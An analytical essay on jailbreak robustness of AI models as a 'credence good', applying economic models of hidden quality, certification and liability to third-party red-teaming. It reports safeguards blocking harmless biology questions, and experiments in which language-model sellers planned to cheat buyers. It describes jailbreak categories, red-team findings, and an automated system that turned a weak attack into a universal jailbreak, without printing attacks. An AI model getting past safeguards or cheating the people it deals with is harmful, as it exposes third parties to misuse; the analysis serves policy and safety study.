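# Jailbreak robustness as a credence good, and whether third-party red-teaming makes it visible

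## What jailbreak robustness is and why customers cannot check it

Jailbreak robustness is the degree to which an AI model's safeguards keep working when someone deliberately tries to get past them. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI sell access to large language models, which answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on request. The strongest of these models can provide enough expertise in chemistry, biology and computer security to help a person do serious damage, so their developers build in safeguards to withhold that help. Very few customers can find out how well those safeguards work. Robustness is therefore what economists call a credence quality, one that buyers have to take on trust because they cannot judge it at reasonable cost even after using the product.

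### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is a technical measure that keeps users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. This is close to the definition in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Developers train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and in some cases monitor its reasoning before it answers. The filters are often classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and outputs. When a classifier is triggered on Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, the system blocks the request and passes it to a less capable model. Developers combine several safeguards in the hope that an attack that gets past one will fail against another.

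A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor jailbreak reaches only the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. The difference matters most for attacks with many steps, because a broader technique is more likely to cover them all, as Anthropic notes in its draft scale of jailbreak severity.

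There is no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal." FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that ranks models by their safeguards, applies the word to an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Anthropic gives no number and describes a universal jailbreak as a method that bypasses the safeguards very broadly. Two testers who both report finding no universal jailbreak may therefore have ruled out different things. When Anthropic rates a jailbreak's severity, it scores breadth along with how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. A narrow technique can still rate as severe if, for example, it reveals a serious, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

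### Why the average is the wrong number

Safety depends on worst-case robustness, meaning how well a model's safeguards hold against the best attack that a determined attacker could find. If the safeguards withstand 999 out of a thousand possible attacks, the model's average robustness is high, but an attacker who knows the remaining method will use it every time and may post it online for others.

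Averages also depend on the attacker's skill. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and found that 63 (6 percent) were universal in at least one domain. When experts guided the assembly of attacks on the same model, 385 out of 500 (77 percent) were. Attackers can also switch to another model when one refuses, so everyone's safety depends heavily on the least robust capable model within reach.

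An ordinary safety test sends a model harmful requests in plain form and counts how often the model complies, but this does not measure jailbreak robustness. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, treats good behaviour on such requests and resistance to attack as separate properties, because two systems with similar scores on the first can differ widely on the second. A customer who types in a few alarming questions and watches the model decline them all has therefore not tested its resistance to attack.

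### Search, experience and credence qualities

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge before purchase, from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only afterwards. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which remain "expensive to judge even after purchase". *Credence Services* (Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014) gives the example of a restaurant meal, which has all three. Diners can see the price on the menu and judge the taste once they start eating, but even after the meal they cannot tell whether the kitchen used organic ingredients as it claims. Most products, including access to an AI model, have a mix of these qualities.

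Price is the clearest search quality. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, as CMOtech UK reported at the launch (a token is a word or a piece of one), and anyone can compare those rates with a rival's before signing up. But the final bill is partly a matter of trust, because the customer cannot verify how many tokens the model used, as Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* The model may produce "Damascus" as two tokens, and a dishonest provider could bill it as four without changing the text. Speed is easier to check, since a customer can time the model in an afternoon's trial. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, count price, interface and response time among the things that users can usually observe, and reliability among those that often stay obscure even after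 use.

False positives, harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, are an experience quality. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including those from people who only wanted help reading their lab results. The system tells users when it hands their request to the weaker model, and Anthropic says many complained. Customers can also see the effect in public test scores before they buy. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93 percent to 56 percent and its rank from second to 94th.

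Any customer can notice false positives, but almost none gets similar feedback about robustness. An accountant may use a model every working day for a year without once trying to get instructions for a weapon out of it. If a stranger succeeds in doing that, the accountant's own sessions look the same as before.

A customer could attack the model himself, but doing so thoroughly is expensive. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic's own teams, the US government, AISI and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using its toolkit would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, if one exists. A company choosing a model for its help desk will not do that for one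 model, let alone for every model on its shortlist.

Frequent refusals are a poor guide to robustness, because a developer can block many innocent questions and still leave a gap somewhere else. They are some evidence of strong safeguards, since Anthropic keeps its safety margin wide partly so that weak attacks will reach only harmless material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's testing. Users could confirm from their own work that blocks had become rarer, but they had only Anthropic's word that it had verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful requests.

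### Where the label fits loosely

The typical credence good in economics textbooks is a repair. The standard survey, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), describes a car owner who knows that the car has broken down but not whether it needs a small adjustment or a new engine. The mechanic finds out by looking under the hood, and can then do too little, do too much, or do the right repair but charge for a more expensive one. All three frauds depend on the seller knowing what the buyer needs when the buyer doesn't. The survey opens with the old advice to ask for the replaced part back, which lets the customer check at least that the mechanic replaced it, but a safeguard leaves the customer no such part to inspect.

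In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) distinguish repairs from goods whose buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, such as organic food, electricity from low-emission plants and dolphin-safe tuna. Jailbreak robustness fits better in the second group. In *Saints and Markets*, Feddersen and Gilligan (2001) show in a formal model that an outside activist who supplies information about such goods can change what firms sell, even though consumers never observe the quality themselves. An outside tester of AI safeguards has much the same role as that activist.

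Unlike a fishing company, which knows how its boats fish, an AI developer does not fully know its model's worst case, because the best attack may be one that nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic has described how teams from AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found blind spots in its filters and built an automated system that refined a weaker attack into an effective universal jailbreak. In June 2026 the company wrote that testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 but that one would probably turn up eventually. A duty to disclose would not achieve what it does for tuna, because a developer can disclose only the weaknesses that somebody has already found. Outside testers therefore have to find weaknesses as well as report them. The developer still knows a good deal more than its customers, from internal tests and from watching how people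 misuse the model.

Robustness also changes over time, unlike the dolphin-safety of a tin of tuna, which is fixed on the day of the catch. A model becomes less robust when someone invents a better attack, and may become more robust when the developer retrains a classifier. Anthropic retrained classifiers for Fable 5 at least twice in the summer of 2026. Any finding about a model's safeguards therefore goes out of date fairly quickly.

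Jailbreak robustness is easier to check than car repair in one respect. Zhang and colleagues observe that an AI provider may not tailor what it supplies to each user the way a doctor or mechanic does. If most customers of a model have the same safeguards, one good test can inform all of them, whereas an honest repair on one car is weak evidence about the next.

### Hidden quality and harm to other people

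A car owner who cannot judge a repair is the one who suffers if it is bad, but a jailbreak harms people other than the customer. The attacker is himself a customer, and he gets what he wanted from the model. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which individuals used AI models to plan mass shootings and bombings, terrorist groups used them in their operations, and states used them for cyberattacks. The victims had no part in the sale of the model. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a transaction an externality.

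Buyers cannot see robustness, and a separate problem is that they may not value it even if they could. A bank that knew exactly how well each model's safeguards hold might still choose the more fragile model, because it is cheaper and interrupts staff less often, and because the likely victims of a biological attack are no more the bank's concern than anyone else's. Full information could even lead buyers to choose the less robust model if the robust one also has more false positives.

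Publishing test results addresses the first problem but does not directly address the second. The usual tools for the second are legal liability, minimum standards and rules on what governments may buy. Zhang and colleagues argue that certification, meaning a truthful statement about quality from someone other than the seller, is not interchangeable with these tools because it works only through what buyers are willing to pay for. In their model the buyer at least benefits from the extra reliability, whereas most of the benefit of jailbreak robustness goes to people other than the buyer.

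Buyers may still have a stake in jailbreak robustness. Some may care about it out of conscience, as some people pay extra for dolphin-safe tuna. A firm that offers the public a chatbot may fear embarrassing screenshots if someone gets it to misbehave. Customers can also lose the service itself. On June 12, 2026, after learning of a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all users until July 1. Whether these concerns earn developers any money is an empirical question, and the evidence can be hard to interpret. If a ranking is published and sales do not change, buyers may not have seen it, may not have understood it, or may have understood it and not cared.

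### What a test can prove

A single universal jailbreak shows that a model's safeguards are weak, but even a thousand failed attacks don't show that they are strong, because the next attack may work. For this reason, Timm and colleagues take failing the minimum standard that accompanies their ranking to mean that a model lacks state-of-the-art security, but they don't treat passing it as a guarantee. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which are often stronger, so even a model that passes has been tested against only part of what a serious attacker might try.

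According to Computer Weekly, every system that AISI had tested by its December 2025 report was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, but the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. Robustness therefore seems to be a matter of how much time or money an attacker needs, rather than a property that a model has or lacks.

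Even a successful attack needs interpreting. Anthropic maintained that the technique behind the June order had reached only routine defensive work, and that many weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company had an interest in saying so, but it is right that the industry has no agreed scale for how bad a jailbreak is. Without one, a customer learns little from hearing that somebody has jailbroken a model.

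Third-party red-teaming, in which people outside the company that made a model try to break its safeguards, is the obvious way to make robustness visible. The question is whether it works, and whether the result is a reputational asset for the developer, meaning a record of quality that brings higher prices, more customers or easier access to markets, and that the developer would lose if quality fell. Red-teaming convincingly makes robustness visible only if independent testers rank the same models in roughly the same order, their findings still hold when new attackers try, and the results reach people who choose between models in a form they can use. The result is a reputational asset only if buyers, insurers or governments treat well-tested models better, and developers lose something when a tester breaks through. The answer could also be partial. Tests might expose the weak models but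 fail to distinguish strong models from lucky ones. Or governments might act on the results while customers ignore them, in which case a developer could still benefit from its robustness by being allowed to sell its model.

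## What economic models predict when quality is hidden

Economists have modelled markets with hidden quality since 1970, and their models predict very different outcomes. In the most pessimistic model, good products disappear from the market. In others, a seller of good products can stay in the market by building a reputation, publishing evidence, or paying an outsider to vouch for it. Whether these predictions apply to jailbreak robustness depends on what buyers eventually learn, how much sellers know about their own product, and who is harmed when quality is poor.

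### The market for lemons

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) presents the bleak model, using second-hand cars as its example. Owners know how good their cars are, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars for sale. Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. Every car should then change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. Cutting the price doesn't help, because owners of the better remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer, so no trade takes place.

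An economics blog post, *Information asymmetry, adverse selection, and large language models* (2024), applies this reasoning to AI safety. If users cannot tell safe models from unsafe ones, they won't pay extra for safety. Safety costs money, so the developers of safe models leave the market. The post also explains why the usual ways of signalling quality work badly for language models. Users cannot judge a model's safety even after using it, so free trials don't reveal it, and careless developers can buy advertising as easily as careful ones.

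The prediction that safe developers will leave the market is probably too strong for robustness. People buy AI models mainly to write, code and look things up, and they can judge much of that for themselves, so a developer with excellent safeguards can stay in business by doing those things well. A used car's quality is also fixed by the time it reaches the market, whereas developers choose how much to spend on safeguards, so the more likely harm is that they spend too little.

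The car owners in Akerlof's example also know more about their cars than an AI developer knows about how its model behaves in the worst case. In that example, trade resumes if buyers and sellers share the same estimate of each car's quality, so a developer's ignorance makes a market collapse less likely. But that ignorance gives nobody a reason to improve the safeguards. Akerlof names guarantees, brands and licences as institutions that arise to counter the problem of hidden quality, and later economists worked out when a brand can counter it.

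### The reputation premium

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked whether the fear of losing customers can keep a firm honest when no court will enforce its promises. Their model favors reputation by assuming that if a firm cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next period and stops buying its high-quality goods. Firms still cheat under ordinary competition, because it pushes the price down to cost and leaves them no profit on future sales to protect.

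Honesty is profitable only if the price stays far enough above cost that future profits are worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler call this premium "protection money" that consumers pay. Rivals cannot undercut it because buyers take a lower price as a sign that the seller intends to cheat, so firms compete by spending on assets that lose their value if customers leave. These assets, such as an expensive sign or a long advertising campaign, act as collateral for the firm's promises.

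Carl Shapiro calculated how large the premium has to be, first in a working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), and then in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). If c(q) is the cost of producing quality q, c(q₀) the cost of the lowest quality on the market, and r the interest rate per period, then the price must be

p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)].

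The premium is the interest on what the seller could save by cutting quality. If good safeguards cost a developer $10 more per customer each month than the bare minimum, and interest is 1 percent a month, a premium of 10 cents would be enough.

The premium is this low only if buyers learn the true quality promptly. Shapiro also considers attributes that are hard to detect even after purchase, such as safety features. If γ is the probability that the true quality stays hidden in any given period, r in the formula becomes r/(1 − γ). In the example above, a 90 percent chance of staying hidden raises the premium from 10 cents to $1, and a 99 percent chance raises it to $10, as much as the safeguards cost. If quality always stays hidden, no price is high enough to give sellers a reason to maintain it.

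γ is very close to 1 for a customer who relies on his own experience of an AI model. Outside testers can lower it, and this may be the most exact economic description of what third-party red-teaming is for. Testers don't have to catch every lapse. In the example, raising the monthly chance of exposure from 1 percent to 10 percent cuts the necessary premium to a tenth. Shapiro's premium also shrinks when people buy more often, and many customers buy access by the month or by the token.

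In these models the seller controls quality, so a bad report proves that it cheated. With jailbreaks, luck also matters. Someone may break a careful developer's safeguards with an attack that nobody had thought of, while a careless developer may escape attention for a year. If buyers punish unlucky failures as harshly as careless ones, developers have less reason to be careful.

A more serious difficulty is that the punishment is losing customers, and a jailbreak that harms strangers gives customers little reason to leave. Klein and Leffler's mechanism works only if buyers want the hidden quality and also hear about it.

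### Why sellers might reveal everything, and why they don't

If reputation is slow, a developer could publish its test results. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argues that sellers will do this even if no law requires it. His example is a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples, who may withhold the number but may not lie about it. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. A seller with even one apple therefore does better to say so, and every seller except the worst discloses.

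Economists call this process unraveling. Paul Milgrom reached the same result in 1981. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) surveys later work and lists eight assumptions behind the result, few of which fit jailbreak robustness well.

| What full disclosure requires | Does robustness fit? |
|---|---|
| Quality has a single dimension | Poorly: safeguards can hold in biology and fail in cybersecurity |
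| Sellers fully know their own quality | No: the best attack may be one that nobody has found |
| Disclosure costs nothing | No: thorough testing is expensive, and details can help attackers |
| The market is a monopoly, or sellers do not react strategically to one another | No: a few large developers watch each other closely |
| Buyers will pay something for any improvement | Doubtful: most of the benefit goes to other people |
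| Buyers are alike | No: a bank and a hobbyist want different things |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Unknown |
| Everyone knows what range of quality is on offer | Only roughly |

The second assumption is probably the biggest problem in applying the model to AI developers. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. If some developers have never commissioned a serious test, one with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one that never tested. Forcing everyone to publish may then backfire. Dranove and Jin describe models in which sellers who must disclose whatever they find choose to investigate less, as a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects. A law that required developers to publish every red-teaming report could have the same effect unless it also required them to do the red-teaming.

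When disclosure is costly, only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose. A seller who scores well today may also hold back for fear of having to publish a worse score later, which is a reasonable worry for a product whose robustness falls whenever someone invents a new attack. Even makers of less harmful cigarettes were reluctant to publish the long-term harms of smoking, because the information would have reduced demand across the whole industry. AI developers may be similarly reluctant to publish a report showing that testers can break every model on the market.

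When quality is too expensive to verify, Grossman suggests that sellers can instead guarantee an outcome that buyers can observe. For example, buyers can't easily check how well a car was built, but they can see when it breaks down, so a seller can guarantee it against breakdown. Bad cars break down more often, so only a good manufacturer can offer this guarantee cheaply. A published jailbreak is somewhat like a breakdown. But the guarantee appeals to buyers because it insures them against a loss, and the buyer of an AI model loses little when a stranger jailbreaks it. A promise to compensate victims would be closer to Grossman's guarantee, and would amount to voluntary liability.

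### Certifiers and the pass mark

A developer whose own claims aren't trusted can ask an outsider to check them, but the outsider has its own interests. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that under a range of conditions a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard. It can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

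*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) gives an example of how a nearly empty certificate can be so profitable. Sellers differ in the chance that their product is good, and each seller knows only its own chance. Buyers know only that the average chance is one half, and will pay 0.25. A certifier then offers a certificate that involves no testing, for a fee of 0.25. Buyers assume that any seller without the certificate has the lowest chance of a good product, so every other seller buys one. Buyers learn almost nothing and still pay 0.25, all of which goes to the certifier.

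In Celik and Strausz's full model, a monopoly certifier offers sellers a choice of tests at different prices. Sellers' choices reveal everything they privately know, but the certifier produces less new information through testing than it could. If it offered weak sellers an informative test at a low price, strong sellers would want that test too, because they are more likely to do well on it. The certifier would then have to charge strong sellers less for their own test. In one version of the model, it does no real testing. This result is discouraging for robustness, where much of what buyers need is new information that even the developer lacks. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should encourage the gathering of new information.

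These results concern certifiers that maximise profit, so they apply to a commercial auditor paid by developers but may not apply to a government institute such as AISI. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Dranove and Jin are less hopeful, because sellers may shop around for a flattering result and publish only that one. They cite emissions-testing garages, which can win business through a reputation for easy passes. A developer that picks its own testers and decides which reports to release could shop around in the same way.

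In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that when testing is voluntary, a certifier can leave the public better informed by reporting only who passed than by publishing exact scores. A certifier that uses a pass mark is therefore not necessarily lazy or greedy. A seller who would barely pass will not pay to publish a mediocre score, but may well pay to join a group whose average quality is higher than its own. The public can learn more from the extra participation than it loses from the missing detail.

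For robustness, though, the pass mark also affects how good the safeguards are. In Albano and Lizzeri's *A monopolistic market for certification*, producers choose their quality, and their incentive to make it high depends on how much information the market has. A developer who can show only that its model passed has an incentive to meet the standard but not to exceed it. If the standard is low, the certificate mostly identifies the developers whose safeguards lag behind the rest.

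### A model of two AI companies

Zhang and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a March 2026 preprint. The preprint is about reliability, meaning mainly how often a model's output contains made-up information, and does not apply the ideas to jailbreaks. The formulas below are from the preprint, but their application to jailbreaks and the numbers are illustrations.

Two companies each decide whether to build a low-quality or a high-quality model. A company that builds a high-quality model can pay for truthful certification before both companies set their prices. Customers differ in how much they favour one company for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a familiar interface.

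| Symbol | Meaning in the model | Counterpart for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Share of users who understand the certificate | Buyers who can make sense of a red-teaming result |
| v | Value of higher quality to a user | What robustness is worth to the buyer |
| ℓ | Inconvenience of the better model | False positives and delays |
| c | Extra cost of serving each user | Running classifiers on every request |
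| t | Strength of users' preferences between companies for other reasons | The same |
| F | Fixed cost of building the better model | Developing and testing the safeguards |

On average, users perceive the better model's advantage as

Δ = λv − ℓ.

Everybody notices the inconvenience, but only those who understand the certificate give the model credit for its quality. If one company offers high quality and the other low, the better company earns

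(3t + Δ − c)²/(18t) − F

before it pays for certification. If both offer low quality, each earns t/2. Comparing the two shows that building the better model can pay only if Δ exceeds c, which means that λv must be greater than ℓ + c. What informed buyers would pay, spread over the whole market, has to exceed the inconvenience and the running cost, with enough left over for the fixed cost and the certificate.

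With t = 1, c = 0.2, ℓ = 0.2 and v = 1, two low-quality companies earn 0.5 each. If a fifth of users understand certification (λ = 0.2), a company that switches to high quality earns only 0.436 before the fixed cost F, so it would lose money even if good safeguards cost nothing to develop. If four fifths understand it (λ = 0.8), the company earns 0.642 before the fixed cost, and switching is profitable as long as F is below 0.142. With no fixed cost, the company breaks even at λ = 0.4.

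The low-λ case is what Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap, in which neither company builds the better model even though people would be better off if one did. Users who can't read a certificate benefit from a more reliable model when they use it, but they don't pay for that benefit in advance. In the example, each user of the better model gains 1, minus 0.4 for inconvenience and running costs. With λ at 0.2, the company offering it would serve about 47 percent of the market. Society would come out ahead for any F up to about 0.28, but the company would lose money at any F.

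So far λ has been fixed, but in the full model the company can raise it by buying more certification, at a cost that climbs steeply. Suppose λ starts at 0.2, and buying x units of certification raises it by x and costs kx²/2. With k = 1, the company does best to raise λ to 0.55. It then earns 0.49 after paying for the certification, just short of the 0.5 it would earn with a low-quality model. If k falls to 0.5, the company raises λ to 1 and earns 0.56. Cheaper or clearer testing can therefore make a robust model worth building when it otherwise would not be, provided that buyers value what the test reveals.

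A company's choice also depends on its rival's. With λ at 0.8, both companies choose high quality if F is below about 0.124, only one does if F is between 0.124 and 0.142, and neither does above that. When both choose it, competition lets them raise prices just enough to cover the extra cost of serving each user, and each is left with 0.5 − F, less than if both had stayed at low quality. Neither switches back, because it would lose customers to the other. Robustness would then be only a defensive asset, since a company would be worse off if it lost it but would earn no extra profit from having it.

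In all these cases v = 1, which suits a user who wants correct answers, but the benefit of resisting jailbreaks goes mostly to people other than the buyer. Suppose the total benefit is still 1 per user, but the buyer gets only 0.1 of it and others get 0.9. Suppose also that every buyer understands the certificate perfectly, so λ = 1. The perceived advantage is then −0.1, and the better company earns 0.405 before the fixed cost, well below 0.5, so it loses by offering higher quality. Better tests and clearer rankings cannot fix this, because λ is already at its maximum.

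Zhang and colleagues leave harm to outsiders out of their equations, although they note that an AI system's buyer, its user and the person it harms are often different people. The true v for robustness is unknown and probably varies widely between buyers.

### Certification, minimum standards and liability

Certification policy works through λ, the share of buyers who understand quality. Common test methods and readable reports increase this share, and subsidies make certification cheaper. These measures could end the quality trap in the first example but would achieve nothing in the second.

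A minimum standard bans the low-quality model, so buyers don't need to judge quality themselves. Zhang and colleagues find that the ban raises welfare if v − ℓ − c is greater than 2F, because both companies then have to pay the fixed cost F. With v = 1, the ban is worthwhile if F is below 0.3. With v = 0.1, the formula makes the ban look harmful because it omits the 0.9 of benefit that goes to strangers. When that benefit is included, the ban is again worthwhile if F is below 0.3.

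Medicine may need reliable AI, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a minimum standard banning unreliable models would also remove fast, cheap tools that are good enough for brainstorming. This objection is weaker for jailbreaks, because an attacker can just as well use a model sold for brainstorming. The risk depends on how dangerous the model's capabilities are, whatever its ordinary customers do with it. Minimum standards can also lower the price premium needed to sustain a reputation for quality. In Shapiro's formula, this happens because raising the lowest permitted quality reduces what a seller could save by cheating.

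Liability changes the developer's costs instead of demand. If high quality prevents an expected harm of d per use and the law makes the developer pay a share m of such harm, the extra cost of quality falls from c to c − md. In the example with v = 0.1 and fully informed buyers, the better company breaks even before fixed costs when md reaches 0.3, which means it pays a third of the harm to outsiders. If only a fifth of buyers understand certificates, the necessary share rises to about 42 percent, so the effect of liability depends very little on whether buyers can read a test report.

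De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, reach a related conclusion in a model that does include harm to third parties. In the model, an expert such as a doctor relies on AI advice that may be false and cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy. Only liability gives the developer a reason to invest. Making the expert liable instead can be better, but only if it leads the expert to check the AI's output. That exception rarely applies to jailbreaks, because the user is the attacker and wants the harmful output. If someone besides the developer is to be liable, a business that runs a chatbot for the public is a more plausible choice than the user, since it can at least monitor its users.

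Liability has practical limits that the algebra leaves out. Zhang and colleagues mention that courts may struggle to trace harm to a particular provider or to separate it from misuse by the user, and that heavy liability could lead developers to make their models refuse too many requests. They suggest reducing liability for providers that pass an audit. This idea is promising for robustness because a certificate that lowers a developer's legal exposure has value even if no customer reads it. The same is true of a test result that a government requires before a model can be sold.

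### What the evidence would have to show

Together, the models imply a set of conditions for robustness to become a reputational asset. Failing to meet one can be enough to prevent this, but a law or purchasing rule can make up for customers who don't understand robustness or don't care about it.

1. **Weaknesses come to light.** Testers need a reasonable chance of noticing poor safeguards while the model is still on sale. Evidence against this would be attackers regularly finding serious gaps in models that testers had passed.
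2. **Results reflect effort more than luck.** Developers that invest more in safeguards should do better with different testers and against new attacks.
3. **Tests separate good models from adequate ones.** If every leading model passes, the test rewards nobody for going further.
4. **Testers gain nothing from leniency, and developers cannot bury bad results.** It matters who pays, who chooses the tester and who decides what to publish.
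5. **The people who choose models see the results and understand them.** This is λ, and experiments on other hidden qualities give some idea of how high it can get.
6. **Those people accept a cost for robustness.** They have to put up with higher prices or more false positives for its sake. Sales that stay flat among well-informed buyers would suggest that v is too low.
7. **Failure costs more than neglect saves.** After a public break, a developer has to lose more in customers, prices, legal costs or permission to sell than it saved by spending less on safeguards.

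## Experiments and field studies of markets with hidden quality

Economists have tested several of these conditions in laboratories and in real markets. The best-known studies cover repairs, restaurant kitchens, factory emissions and website privacy, so they apply to jailbreaks only by analogy. In these studies, quality improved mainly when a rule required sellers to supply it, or when an inspector independent of the sellers gave a clear result to people who had a reason to act on it.

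### A laboratory market for repairs

In a 2011 experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, 936 students traded for real money over 16 rounds, in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In each round, a buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be small or large. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. Only the seller knew which treatment the buyer needed. A successful treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer, who had to pay even if it failed. A buyer who stayed out of the market got 1.6 points.

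The researchers tested all 16 combinations of four rules, each either on or off. Liability required sellers to fix the problem. Verifiability required them to charge for the treatment they had supplied, so buyers knew what they had received but not whether they had needed it. Reputation let buyers recognise a seller they had dealt with before. Competition let them choose among four sellers after seeing the prices.

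| Rules in force | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Large problems that sellers left unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 93% | 46% | 36% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | none possible |

Standard theory predicts that either liability or verifiability alone is enough to make this market work perfectly, but only liability came close. An AI developer that publishes a list of its safeguards gives customers roughly what verifiability provides. They learn that the model has refusal training and a classifier, but not whether these safeguards are good enough.

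Reputation alone brought in more buyers but did not make sellers fix more problems. Buyers earned less on average than they would have by staying out of the market, and Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may even have made them too trusting. Reputation probably had little effect on sellers because cheating was hard to detect. A buyer with a small problem could not discover that the seller would have left a large one unfixed, and buyers never learned how a seller had treated others.

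Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, in which buyers always found out if a seller had cheated them. Reputation had a large effect in those experiments, and showing buyers how sellers had treated everyone else did not increase it. Detecting cheating therefore seems to matter more than publicizing it. AI customers are in a worse position than the students, who at least lost points when a treatment failed, so someone else has to detect cheating for them.

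The experiment also shows why enforced quality may not benefit sellers. When sellers faced both liability and competition, they earned between 1.15 and 1.31 points per round on average, less than the 1.6 they would have earned without trading. Because they all supplied good treatment, they could compete only on price, and buyers kept the gains.

Liability in the laboratory was also perfectly enforced, because the software removed the option of leaving a problem unfixed. Real courts would face the difficulties of proof that Zhang and colleagues describe.

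### Markets with AI sellers and buyers

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, put language models into a one-round version of the same market. Four copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered treatments to four other copies, and Erlei ran 40 such markets for each combination of rules and instructions. Every buyer approached a seller when there was liability, and none did without it.

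The buyers were usually right to stay away, because sellers told to maximise their own income, or given no stated goal, mostly set out to cheat. But buyers could not see the sellers' instructions, so they also avoided sellers told to maximise the total payoff, even though these would have treated them honestly. Much as in Akerlof's used-car market, good quality went unsold because sellers had no credible way to show it.

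People did better than the models. With no rule to protect them, 66 percent of human buyers approached human sellers, most of whom were honest, and 44 to 50 percent approached AI sellers. Under a liability rule, 77 or 78 percent approached either kind of seller.

Another of Erlei's experiments comes closer to certification. Human sellers could hand their decisions to the model and choose its goal, and some buyers could see which goal each seller had chosen. With no other rule in force, showing the goals raised the share of buyers who approached a seller from 66 to 80 percent. The share who chose a self-interested AI fell from 53 to 11 percent, while the share who chose one that maximised the total payoff rose from 20 to 58 percent. Once buyers could see the goals, they were willing to pay more for the second AI, which charged up to 8 points, while the self-interested one charged at most 5.

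This is good evidence that disclosure can create a premium, but it comes from favourable conditions. The experimenter assured buyers that the displayed goal was the real one, and an AI developer's customers have no such assurance. The goal also protected the buyer's own money. Sellers earned the most, 1.9 points each instead of 1.5, in a version where every AI seller was self-interested and buyers were not told. Sellers as a group therefore had no reason to ask for the disclosure rule.

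Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and added markets that lasted 16 rounds. In the longer markets with no institutional rule, prices fell and almost all buyers were trading by the fourth round. Buyers continued to trade even though sellers instructed to pursue their own income still planned to leave nearly every large problem unfixed.

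Letting buyers recognise individual sellers had no consistent effect. When sellers were self-interested, it cut the four buyers' combined earnings from $160 to $55, less than the roughly $102 they could have had by never trading. When sellers had no stated goal, it raised the buyers' earnings from $103 to $184. Erlei and Meub found that the buyers focused mainly on low prices and ignored what the prices implied about a seller's incentives. Sellers who attracted any customers typically had about three of the four buyers, compared with about one and a half in the matching human experiments.

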